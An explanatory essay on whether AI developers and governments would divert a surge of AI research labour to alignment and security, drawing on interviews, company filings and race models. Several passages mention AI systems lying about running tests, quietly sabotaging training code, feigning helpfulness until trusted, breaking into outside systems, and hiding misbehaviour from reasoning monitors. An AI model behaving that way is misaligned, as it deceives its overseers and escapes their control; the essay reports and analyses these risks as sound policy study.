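# Would AI companies and governments turn a surge of AI labour toward alignment and security?

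## The plan to use AI to make AI safe, and what it asks of institutions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build many of the world's most capable AI systems, and AI systems do a growing part of the research that goes into their own successors. All three companies have said that they will also use AI to make later AI safe. For this to work, AI systems have to be able to do safety research and do it honestly, but the plan also depends on institutions. At some point a company would have to put researchers, chips and AI systems on safety work instead of on building a stronger model, while its rivals carried on building. Governments could require this shift, pay for some of the work, or leave it to the companies.

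A company would have to divide its AI labour, the research and engineering work that AI systems do, among capabilities, alignment and security work. Capabilities work makes AI systems more able. Alignment work is research to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Security work protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), company systems and outside software from theft, intrusion and misuse, including by AI agents. A developer's safety share is the fraction of its staff, compute or AI labour that goes to alignment and security. Within one company, the share can differ a good deal depending on which of these is measured, since one researcher may direct a hundred AI agents and another none.

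*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. It estimates that the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the efficiency with which that hardware runs a model of given ability grows about tenfold. Together, these let the AI workforce grow about 25-fold a year, compared with roughly 4% for human research effort. These trends are from early 2025 and may not hold. If they did, 1,000 human-equivalent workers would become 5,000 in six months and 25,000 in a year. A company that took six months to agree on how to divide its AI workforce would find that the workforce had grown fivefold in the meantime.

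### From one model to the next

Under the plan, a developer first trains a model good enough to do AI research. Before building a much stronger successor, the developer sets many copies of the model to work on the successor's safety. The copies devise training methods, build tools that monitor the new system or look inside it, and search the company's software for security flaws. Staff check the results. Once they have reason to trust the successor, it does the same work for the system after it.

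Ajeya Cotra set out this reasoning in an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, and has since joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She granted that the plan sounds crazy, because it expects the source of the problem to solve it, but argued that people have often done this with general-purpose technologies. Cars helped criminals and then the police, and computers made possible both hacking and the automated monitoring that catches it. She thought the difference with AI is that there may be very little time to do this.

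Cotra replied to the objection that nobody should ask an untrustworthy AI to make AI trustworthy. Under the plan, she said, developers would start out unsure whether their systems were aligned, and would use monitoring, restrictions and checks to get useful work out of them anyway. She also argued that the problem extends beyond alignment research, because a system trying to take power would have as much reason to do a bad job on defences against bioweapons.

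### What the companies have written

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) sets a goal of building, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. It gives safety as one reason for building the system: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." That sentence describes what the system could do and does not specify how much of its time would go to safety. The document also warns that OpenAI cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities.

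OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), was more definite in *An Alien Mind*, writing that the company must focus its increasingly automated research on new alignment and monitoring methods. He added that it has passed over extra work on mathematical ability because automated alignment research and self-improvement seemed more urgent. Yet the first of his three priorities is to build an automated researcher, iterate with it on alignment and find ways for people to stay involved. This combines capabilities and alignment work, and he doesn't specify how to divide effort between them. Pachocki also thinks the two are hard to separate in practice, since past advances in alignment came out of general AI research. That would make it hard to measure the share of research that goes to safety.

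Anthropic has made similar statements. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Anthropic delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. It says this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same, and argues that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would then matter much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on AI systems helping people judge the output of other AI systems, which the company calls amplified oversight. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that all three companies' plans give AI a growing role in safety, though some are more explicit than others about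 expecting a distinct period when this becomes urgent.

Wiblin, who conducted the interview, wrote in his summary that no company had committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labour. OpenAI had once promised 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023 for safety work, but neither of its September 2026 documents specifies a share of anything. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation in five areas, none of which, as he names them, is a minimum share for safety: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (independent assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's), speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

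### The window, and the right kind of AI

Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research but is not yet beyond human control. The plan assumes that this period will happen, that people can notice it coming, and that it will last at least six months to a year even without a deliberate slowdown. If a system went from ordinary to vastly superhuman within days or weeks of crossing some threshold, people would have no time to redirect AI labour toward alignment and security, and they probably wouldn't notice the change until it was too late.

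The start of a surge in AI labour is hard to notice. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra doubted that benchmark scores would lead anyone to raise the alarm, because models keep reaching the top of each test without the world changing much. She would rather know the share of a company's code changes that AI both writes and reviews, because it shows how capable the systems are and how much authority people have given them. The clearest sign would be a company finding that it makes discoveries faster than before, but this would come late, and companies have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves.

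The plan also assumes that AI becomes good at safety research at about the time it becomes good at AI research. Cotra described an unlucky ordering in which systems excel at something like making the next model learn from less data, but are useless for protective work. Her interviewer objected that such a narrow system would not be very dangerous. She answered that it might still find the design for a dangerous system through something close to a blind search. Before that, there could be months in which everyone knew that AI was accelerating but could do nothing useful with it.

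There is some reason to expect a better order than that. Much alignment research consists of running machine-learning experiments, and Cotra said that the people she knew who got large speed-ups from AI were safety researchers. She expects AI to be weaker at work further from coding and experiments, with policy design and negotiation among the doubtful cases. Pachocki, who works at OpenAI, says that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. This affects alignment too, because whether a model will behave well in situations it never met in training is among the harder things to measure. As a partial remedy, Cotra suggests using AI that is good at AI research to fill in the missing skills, which would use up some of the AI labour and some of the time available.

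### How much of the research AI already does

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher, ranked by use, was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

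As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI sorts that output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, but not by purpose, so the figures cannot show how much of this labour went to safety.

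Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads". Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's September figure. In its post on the measurement, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising, and said its own models had made the ratings.

An outside estimate followed on 5 November, when METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80%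 of the speed-up to AI's part in research and little to growth in computing power, but it was also uncertain about that percentage. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

Readers cannot check much of this. Diario Popular reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR told the public they would have to rely on its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

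OpenAI explains its own acceleration differently. *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, summarises an essay of 22 November in which Pachocki credited the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research investment and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He thought AI might help to find improvements in pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a large model, as early as 2027. The two companies may really differ, or they may define "automation" differently. In both cases, a doubling with AI mostly in an assistant's role is well short of the ten or more years of ordinary progress in a year or two that Cotra has in mind, so late 2026 looks more like the lead-up to crunch time.

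### Between full speed and a full pause

Cotra suggested to 80,000 Hours that carrying on and stopping, the two options people usually debate in public, are the ends of a scale. At one end, which she takes to be the default, nearly all AI labour goes into making AI better and making more of it. At the other end is a full pause, with no AI labour going into that work. A developer or a government can aim anywhere in between and move along the scale in small steps.

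On this view, redirection also gives people a way to use a pause, since existing AI systems can do protective work during it. It can even be a reason to advance capabilities a little further, if the next system would still be controllable and much better at, for example, defending against pathogens. But if the default were one year from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI, Cotra would want to stretch it to ten or twenty, and she would rather advance gradually than stop for a decade and then jump. She likewise hopes that companies will raise the share of their internal computing devoted to safety year by year, because large corporations are bad at sudden reversals.

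Anthropic has since taken a small step along the scale. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and it has delayed pretraining its next model. Amodei said the wait could grow over time. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable, as he wrote in an essay the same day.

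A two-week waiting period is short compared with a window of six months to a year, and older models can presumably keep doing research in the meantime. It matters more relative to a developer's lead, the number of months by which its best model is ahead of the next developer's. Cotra guessed that the top companies would be within about a month of each other when crunch time began, so the front-runner could lose half its lead by waiting. A waiting period also does not by itself determine what share of the new model's labour will go to safety afterwards.

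### Resources and diligence

The plan requires an institution to commit resources, including staff, compute and AI labour. Redirecting AI labour largely means redirecting compute, because the agents run on chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve paying customers. The plan also requires diligence in carrying out the work, which includes reading what the agents produce, repeating an experiment whose result looks too good, and halting a training run when a monitor flags something, even if the deadline is close.

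An institution can provide resources for alignment without diligence, or the reverse. A company might give half its AI labour to alignment but accept the output mostly unread. Another might have a careful safety team with too little compute to test anything at the scale that matters. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking everything slows the work down, while not checking gives the AI systems the power to take over. Checking may also be getting harder. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which has been its main method of monitoring. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far monitoring can be trusted.

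Governments face the same two demands. They can legislate or spend, but officials must also understand the evidence companies submit. Cotra doubted that an agency with ten or even fifty people working on the subject could interpret that evidence fast enough to act on it.

There are four main views on whether institutions would do what the plan asks. The most hopeful is that developers will voluntarily redirect AI labour toward alignment and security as the danger becomes clear. Cotra leans toward the opposite view, that competition will keep most of it on capabilities. Others would use binding rules to force companies to redirect it, but a regulator would need a way to enforce them. Some doubt that the share of resources spent on safety decides the outcome, because a small share might be enough if alignment is easy, and even a very large one might fail if alignment is hard or the work is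 careless.

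## The case that developers will redirect AI labour on their own

Much of the case that developers will act before a law requires them to comes from two people at Anthropic, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, and he told Wiblin in an interview recorded that July that he is not a neutral party. Both men expect companies to do a good deal voluntarily, but neither thinks that will be enough. Karnofsky sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, and Amodei wants legislation. Their arguments, together with some points from Cotra, support the view that AI labour will move toward alignment and security as the danger grows.

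### Danger that people can see

A weak model that misbehaves does little harm, so a developer gains little by spending more to make it safe. The gain grows as models become more dangerous. Suppose that moving a tenth of a company's AI labour to safety would cut the chance of a disaster by a fifth and shorten the company's lead by a month. If the chance of disaster was 0.1%, the move would lower it by 0.02 percentage points, and the company might well refuse. If the chance was 10%, the same move would lower it by two percentage points. The company's leaders would suffer in the disaster along with everyone else, so even a selfish developer might move labour once it believed the higher figure.

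Amodei's position has shifted. In June 2026 he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the previous few months. His main example was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and the discovery that frontier models seriously threaten cybersecurity. By November he still held the theory on which he had founded Anthropic, but he was convinced that developers also had to slow down enough to get through this period safely.

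Mythos is also a case of a developer acting on a danger it could see. Amodei described what happened in a public reply to a critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Until then, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. So some of the new AI labour did go to security first. But Anthropic held back sales, which does not stop a company from using the model in its own research. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot through choices like this, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

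The argument also holds only if the people in charge believe in the danger. Karnofsky told Wiblin in July 2025 that too many players in AI "don't believe in the risks" and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down. In September 2026 the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei in calling for a slowdown, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. More AI leaders now at least say they see the danger, so Karnofsky's description looks dated for those companies.

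### What customers notice

Developers also have commercial reasons to want well-behaved models. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to tell investors what could hurt its business. It warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and results, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. It also warned that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", a phrase quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

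That expense could be very large. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so withdrawing the newest ones would remove much of what the company sells. But delay would also be expensive, because so much revenue depends on new models. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors.

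Commercial pressure should therefore lead developers to fund a lot of alignment work on failures that customers notice. A coding agent that deletes files or lies about having run the tests will lose customers quickly. This reasoning doesn't extend to hidden failures. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argues that an AI could cause a disaster without anyone realising that an AI was responsible. Many customers use models under policies that delete every exchange. If a model did harm with a customer's credentials, investigators might blame the customer and would have no log showing otherwise. Keeping the logs is technically easy, he says, but customers' privacy and business demands often prevent it, so here commercial pressure makes a failure harder to find.

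Karnofsky also describes a misaligned model whose best strategy is to be helpful and honest until people have put it in charge of nearly everything. Such a model would be an excellent product until then. Anthropic told investors that its models could pass flaws on to their successors in ways "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Sales give a developer little reason to look for such flaws. It has more reason to look when it uses the models itself, because an agent that quietly sabotages training code harms the developer first. But it won't assign people or other agents to search until it suspects something.

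An incident at one developer can also harm the others. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives each developer a reason to share safety methods with its rivals, but it also means that a careless developer bears only part of the harm it causes. Some protective work also has few buyers. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that society spends little of its income on biodefence now, and that AI companies will be tempted to use AI labour for whatever people most want to buy. Security is a partial exception, since companies pay for it.

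### Cheaper work and small steps

A growing AI workforce lets a developer expand safety work without cutting anything else. Suppose a company's AI workforce grows from 1,000 to 5,000 in six months, in line with Forethought's estimate, while the company raises the share working on safety from 10% to 30%. Safety work grows fifteenfold, from 100 workers to 1,500, and capabilities work still nearly quadruples, from 900 to 3,500.

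The increase can also follow a schedule, as Cotra hopes, so that no sudden shift is needed. She would like companies to report honestly how much human labour, fine-tuning and inference (the computing used to run finished models) they devote to safety and how much to capabilities. Such reports would show whether a company was keeping to its schedule, but she worries that they might create perverse incentives.

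This arithmetic leaves out competition. A competitor that kept its safety share at 10% would have 4,500 workers on capabilities, almost 30% more than the company that raised its share to 30%. AI also makes capabilities work cheaper, so a developer that uses AI labour for safety still gives up valuable capabilities work. That would change if progress in capabilities came to depend mainly on something other than labour, such as chips for large training runs. Extra AI researchers would then add little to capabilities, and a developer could more easily spare them for safety, provided the safety work did not need the same chips.

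Karnofsky's strategy centres on cheap safety measures. He wants a competitive company to invent them and other companies to adopt them, partly because they feel some pressure to. His model is the cage-free egg campaign that Open Philanthropy funded. Advocates asked grocers and fast-food chains for pledges, and the companies agreed quickly because protests were bad publicity and the change was cheap. He estimated that about half of the pledges, maybe more, had held up, and said that advocates had kept pressing where they had not. Karnofsky is content with this because he aims to make the situation better, not necessarily good.

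The comparison fits measures such as keeping logs or running an extra test better than it fits a large shift of AI labour. A company with a rival a month behind would give up a lot by redirecting thirty per cent of its AI workforce, and if it only partly kept a pledge to do so, that might not be enough.

### The race to the top

Amodei uses "race to the top" to describe how good practices spread between companies, not a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have given the same reason. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has been making this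 request since at least November 2024, when he told the journalist Eric Newcomer that the other company "gets really sick of it" after five written explanations (Sukheja, *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*).

Researchers could have a strong influence on AI companies, because the companies compete fiercely to hire them. In March 2026 Amodei told investors that Anthropic employees had turned down $100 million offers from Meta because of Anthropic's mission, and that only two had gone directly to Meta after it approached them, according to Exame's *CEO da Anthropic diz que funcionários permanecem na empresa por 'missão'* (2026). If researchers care that much about a company's mission, a company they consider irresponsible will have to pay them far more or change how it behaves.

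This is Amodei's account of his own staff, though, and he seems to have become less sure of it. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* reports, citing Axios, that he is concerned some recent recruits are coming for the money. Anthropic has grown from about 1,000 employees in November 2024 to about 5,300. Competition for recruits can also discourage a company from slowing down. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic did so, its rivals would find it easier to hire people who want to be at the frontier and win. Mowshowitz, writing about Amodei's essay in thezvi, worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it. That might not matter much here if the mistake still leads those companies to copy a good practice.

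Amodei does not name the practices or the companies that copied them. The best recent example is the embedded evaluator. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI followed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between companies and the US government, then recommended similar steps for the industry. Publicity seems more likely to have prompted OpenAI's commitment than anything recruits told the company. Mowshowitz calls the commitments excellent but reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

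Practices that cost sales have spread less. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse also block many legitimate questions, and Amodei says in his reply to the critic that competitors "sometimes sell against us" by advertising more permissive models. He also believes that Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, including those operating through third countries. Devoting a large share of AI labour to safety would be expensive and hard to see, unlike the visible and fairly cheap practice that rivals have partly copied. Recruits can't choose between two companies based on that share if neither publishes it.

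### Does the leader pull the others upward or forward?

Amodei acknowledges that his strategy, the race to the top, works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz's main objection is that by trying to lead, Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. If even the best practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, improving them doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. Trying to lead is even harder to justify because, as Amodei concedes, the race to the top still works to some extent from second place.

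Anthropic's plans for its AI labour give the objection some weight. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that the business plan centres on recursive self-improvement, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it, and that the company will not slow down alone. A prospectus is written for investors, so it may understate what the founders would give up for safety. Still, it is evidence against the leader moving most of its AI labour to alignment and security unprompted.

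Karnofsky replies that the race would go on anyway. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly, because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He thinks the result would be worse overall. This is a good answer to people who want Anthropic to quit, but it helps less in deciding whether Anthropic needs to lead or could follow closely and still influence the others. Amodei says he has learned from experience that leading is far more effective, but he doesn't estimate how much leading has sped up his rivals.

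### Why not already?

Developers' current staffing is a simpler reason for doubt, since most of their researchers work on capabilities. A company willing to put most of its human-level AI systems on safety later could put most of its human researchers on safety now. If its excuse for not doing so is competition, it will probably have the same excuse later, because a rival will probably still be a few months behind.

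Defenders can reply that today's models are not dangerous enough to justify redirecting AI labour now, and that a strong position now will give a careful company more influence later. This is coherent, but outsiders still cannot tell which developers will redirect labour later, because until the time comes, one that intends to can behave exactly like one that never will.

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI-safety advocacy group, listed nine of Anthropic's actions over the previous year and concluded that the company is primarily trying to win the race to superintelligence. The actions included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy internal spending on faster AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped commitments to slow or stop unilaterally. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei called the compute and research spending ordinary business and defended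 the new policy as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better.

Amodei also argued that the sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety far outweigh Calvin's list. He cited the Mythos delay, the biological filters, and support for state AI laws when regulation was unpopular. These sacrifices are substantial, and they count against the idea that a developer will never give up money for safety. But in most of them Anthropic gave up sales or political goodwill rather than research effort. The months of work it put into improving the biological filters come closest to a shift of research effort. Amodei's examples are therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic will accept lower sales for the sake of safety than that it will build more slowly.

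### What the view predicts

If developers will redirect AI labour on their own, the share of their staff, compute and AI labour that goes to safety should rise as models become more capable, even before any law requires it. A frightening incident should speed up the increase, which should last after public attention has moved on. The staff and compute that developers moved after their agents broke into outside systems in 2026 are an early test. Some of the new effort should also go to failures that customers cannot see, as well as to repairing recent public failures.

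If the hopeful view is right, rivals should begin to match each other's expensive safety measures as well as the cheap ones. Above all, the share of AI labour that a developer devotes to safety should not fall when a competitor releases a stronger model. If it does fall then, or if developers increase only the safety work that outsiders can see, the hopeful view is probably wrong.

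## The case that competition will keep AI labour on capabilities

Cotra thinks that if the plan to use AI for safety fails, the most likely reason is that companies never really carry it out. She told 80,000 Hours that competitors would put them under tremendous pressure just as their AI labour became most valuable, and that they had made no commitment strong enough to withstand it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable human researchers might put only 100 of them, a thousandth of the workforce, on AI safety, though that could still be more safety labour than it had before.

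Wiblin had expected Cotra to name a different cause, that alignment turns out to be extremely hard. She thought this possible but less likely. She is fairly hopeful that developers can get useful work even from early systems they don't trust, so she thinks companies will probably be able to do much more safety work but choose not to.

Cotra's 100 in 100,000 is an illustration, and it looks low beside a recent figure from Anthropic. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. If the company divided its AI labour the same way, 6,000 of the 100,000 would work on safety, which is sixty times her number. However, one week's compute at one company is a weak guide to how it will use AI labour later. The company would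 also be applying its present priorities to a larger workforce rather than redirecting labour toward safety.

### Present staffing as a forecast

The simplest forecast is that developers will assign AI researchers as they now assign human ones, mostly to capabilities. A company can excuse this by saying that a rival is only a few months behind, and it could use the same excuse for each new system until it had built one it could not control.

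The comparison between human and AI researchers is imperfect. A company can't turn a hundred chip-efficiency specialists into alignment researchers in a week, but it can move AI agents to alignment in an afternoon, provided they are good at the work. AI could therefore relieve some of today's imbalance, which may come from a shortage of suitable people. However, Anthropic's 6% was a share of compute, which is already easy to reassign, so a shortage of people may not fully explain that figure.

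Another reply is that the share of labour spent on safety may not need to rise. Suppose a company has 5% of its researchers on alignment and AI multiplies everyone's output equally. Alignment work then speeds up as much as capabilities work, so alignment might keep up with capabilities. That depends on how much harder AI systems become to make safe as they grow more capable.

### Why a narrow lead lowers safety

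Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the argument about competition mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, *c*, between zero and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so precautions always slow a team down. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

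A team values succeeding first at 1, a rival succeeding first at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that fears what a rival or a foreign government would do with powerful AI has high enmity in this sense, even if its motives are good.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it will hold back as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, so it sets its safety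 at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity *e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader wins the race in both cases. It takes the risk only because, if it were more careful, the second team would have a reason to take an even greater risk. *Racing to the Precipice* presents this as a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Real teams might reach it gradually because, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out in restating the model, each firm that cuts safety to improve its chances of winning encourages its competitors to do the same.

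More teams make the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. With enmity and *μ* both set at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average risk of disaster of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Risk also rises when *μ* is low, because a team can then gain a lot of ground by skimping on precautions. Surprisingly, the risk with two teams falls from 67% to 50% if neither knows its own capability or the other's. According to the survey of race models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

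These results depend heavily on the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down and that the race has a single winner. Yet AI companies have sold competing products for years, and those in second place have still earned billions. If that continues, enmity may stay low and the leader could take more precautions. But if recursive self-improvement gives one company a permanent lead, coming second could be worth very little. thezvi reads Anthropic as claiming in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, which points to the second possibility.

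### When stronger models are harder to make safe

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a later model in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a bigger effort improves its chances without guaranteeing victory. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster that harms all of them, whether or not it wins.

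Safety improves with the compute a player spends on it, but falls as the player's system becomes more capable. In symbols, performance is *p* = *B X*ₚ^β and safety is *s* = *A X*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ), where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute spent on each, and *s* is the odds that the player avoids causing a disaster. The exponents β and α measure how strongly performance and safety respond to extra compute, and *A* and *B* are constants. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra resources an aligned system needs compared with an equivalent unaligned one.

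A player that increases its spending but keeps the same safety share becomes safer only if α is greater than θβ. In one case that Jensen and colleagues work through, safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, so α and β are both 0.5 and the player becomes safer only if θ is below 1. If θ is 1.5, a company that quadruples its compute and keeps the same split will see its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29%. To keep the odds steady while quadrupling its capabilities compute, it would have to spend eight times as much on safety, which would raise a 10% safety share to 18%. If θ is 0.5, the same split would make the company safer as it grew.

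So the reply that 5% might be enough could be right, but only if the safety tax is small. In 2023 there was some evidence that safety improves with compute in roughly this way, though much less evidence than there was for performance. The values of θ here are assumptions. The model also covers compute rather than labour, and its players choose only once and can't enter or leave the race.

It does support the idea that a large lead helps. If one player gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals practically can't compete, so it can turn its attention from performance to safety. The chance of a safe outcome then approaches 100%. However, a small advantage may do harm, and so may helping a player who is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others. This counts against the hope that a slightly more careful company can make the race safe by staying slightly ahead.

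When the safety tax is small or negative, for instance because customers will buy only safe systems, even closely matched developers stay careful. The trade-off between safety and performance therefore affects the result more than competition alone. The two models' results on information are harder to reconcile. Jensen and colleagues summarise related work in which revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

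### What a three-month lead can pay for

Suppose a lab has all its research labour on capabilities and moves 30% of it to safety for 12 months, while a rival three months behind keeps its allocation unchanged. If progress is proportional to labour, the lab makes 8.4 months' worth of progress in the year, 3.6 months less than it otherwise would have. It ends the year a little over half a month behind the rival.

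Progress might instead be proportional to the square root of labour, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips. The lab then keeps about 84% of its speed, loses about two months, and is still a month ahead at the end of the year. With a three-month lead, it could move about 44% of its labour off capabilities for a year before the rival caught up, compared with 25% if progress is proportional to labour. With a one-month lead, which is Cotra's guess for the start of crunch time, it could move only about 16%, or 8% if progress is proportional to labour.

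If the rival also moves 30% of its labour to safety work, both labs slow down equally and the leader stays ahead by the same amount of progress. Its lead in time grows slightly, to 4.3 months if progress is proportional to labour, because the slower rival takes longer to cover the gap. An agreement between these two labs would therefore remove most of the competitive disadvantage of safety work.

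A third developer could spoil the agreement by refusing to join. If it starts four months behind the leader, then after a year of proportional progress the leader would be less than half a month ahead of it. (Yeni Şafak, citing the research institute Epoch AI, reports that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months.) The second lab, which started a month ahead of the third, would be 2.6 months behind it. The second lab therefore has the most to lose from an agreement that leaves anyone out.

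The example assumes that safety work doesn't help capabilities, which isn't quite true, and that progress is otherwise steady. If AI does much of the research, a lab that slows down will have weaker AI researchers the following month, so its losses would compound.

### Investors, habit and other uses for AI labour

A company that used its lead this way would have to justify doing so to investors. In the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni describe, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said their returns were unclear. It had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive researchers and safety. It also told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts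 AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Large fixed costs add to the pressure. Since late 2025, Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers. Yeni Şafak puts that at nearly 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026. Anthropic owes the money whatever happens to sales. Its customers mostly pay by use, so slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default, NDTV Profit reports. Using chips for alignment experiments doesn't directly help to pay these bills. The pressure is probably weaker at Google DeepMind, whose parent company has a large advertising business.

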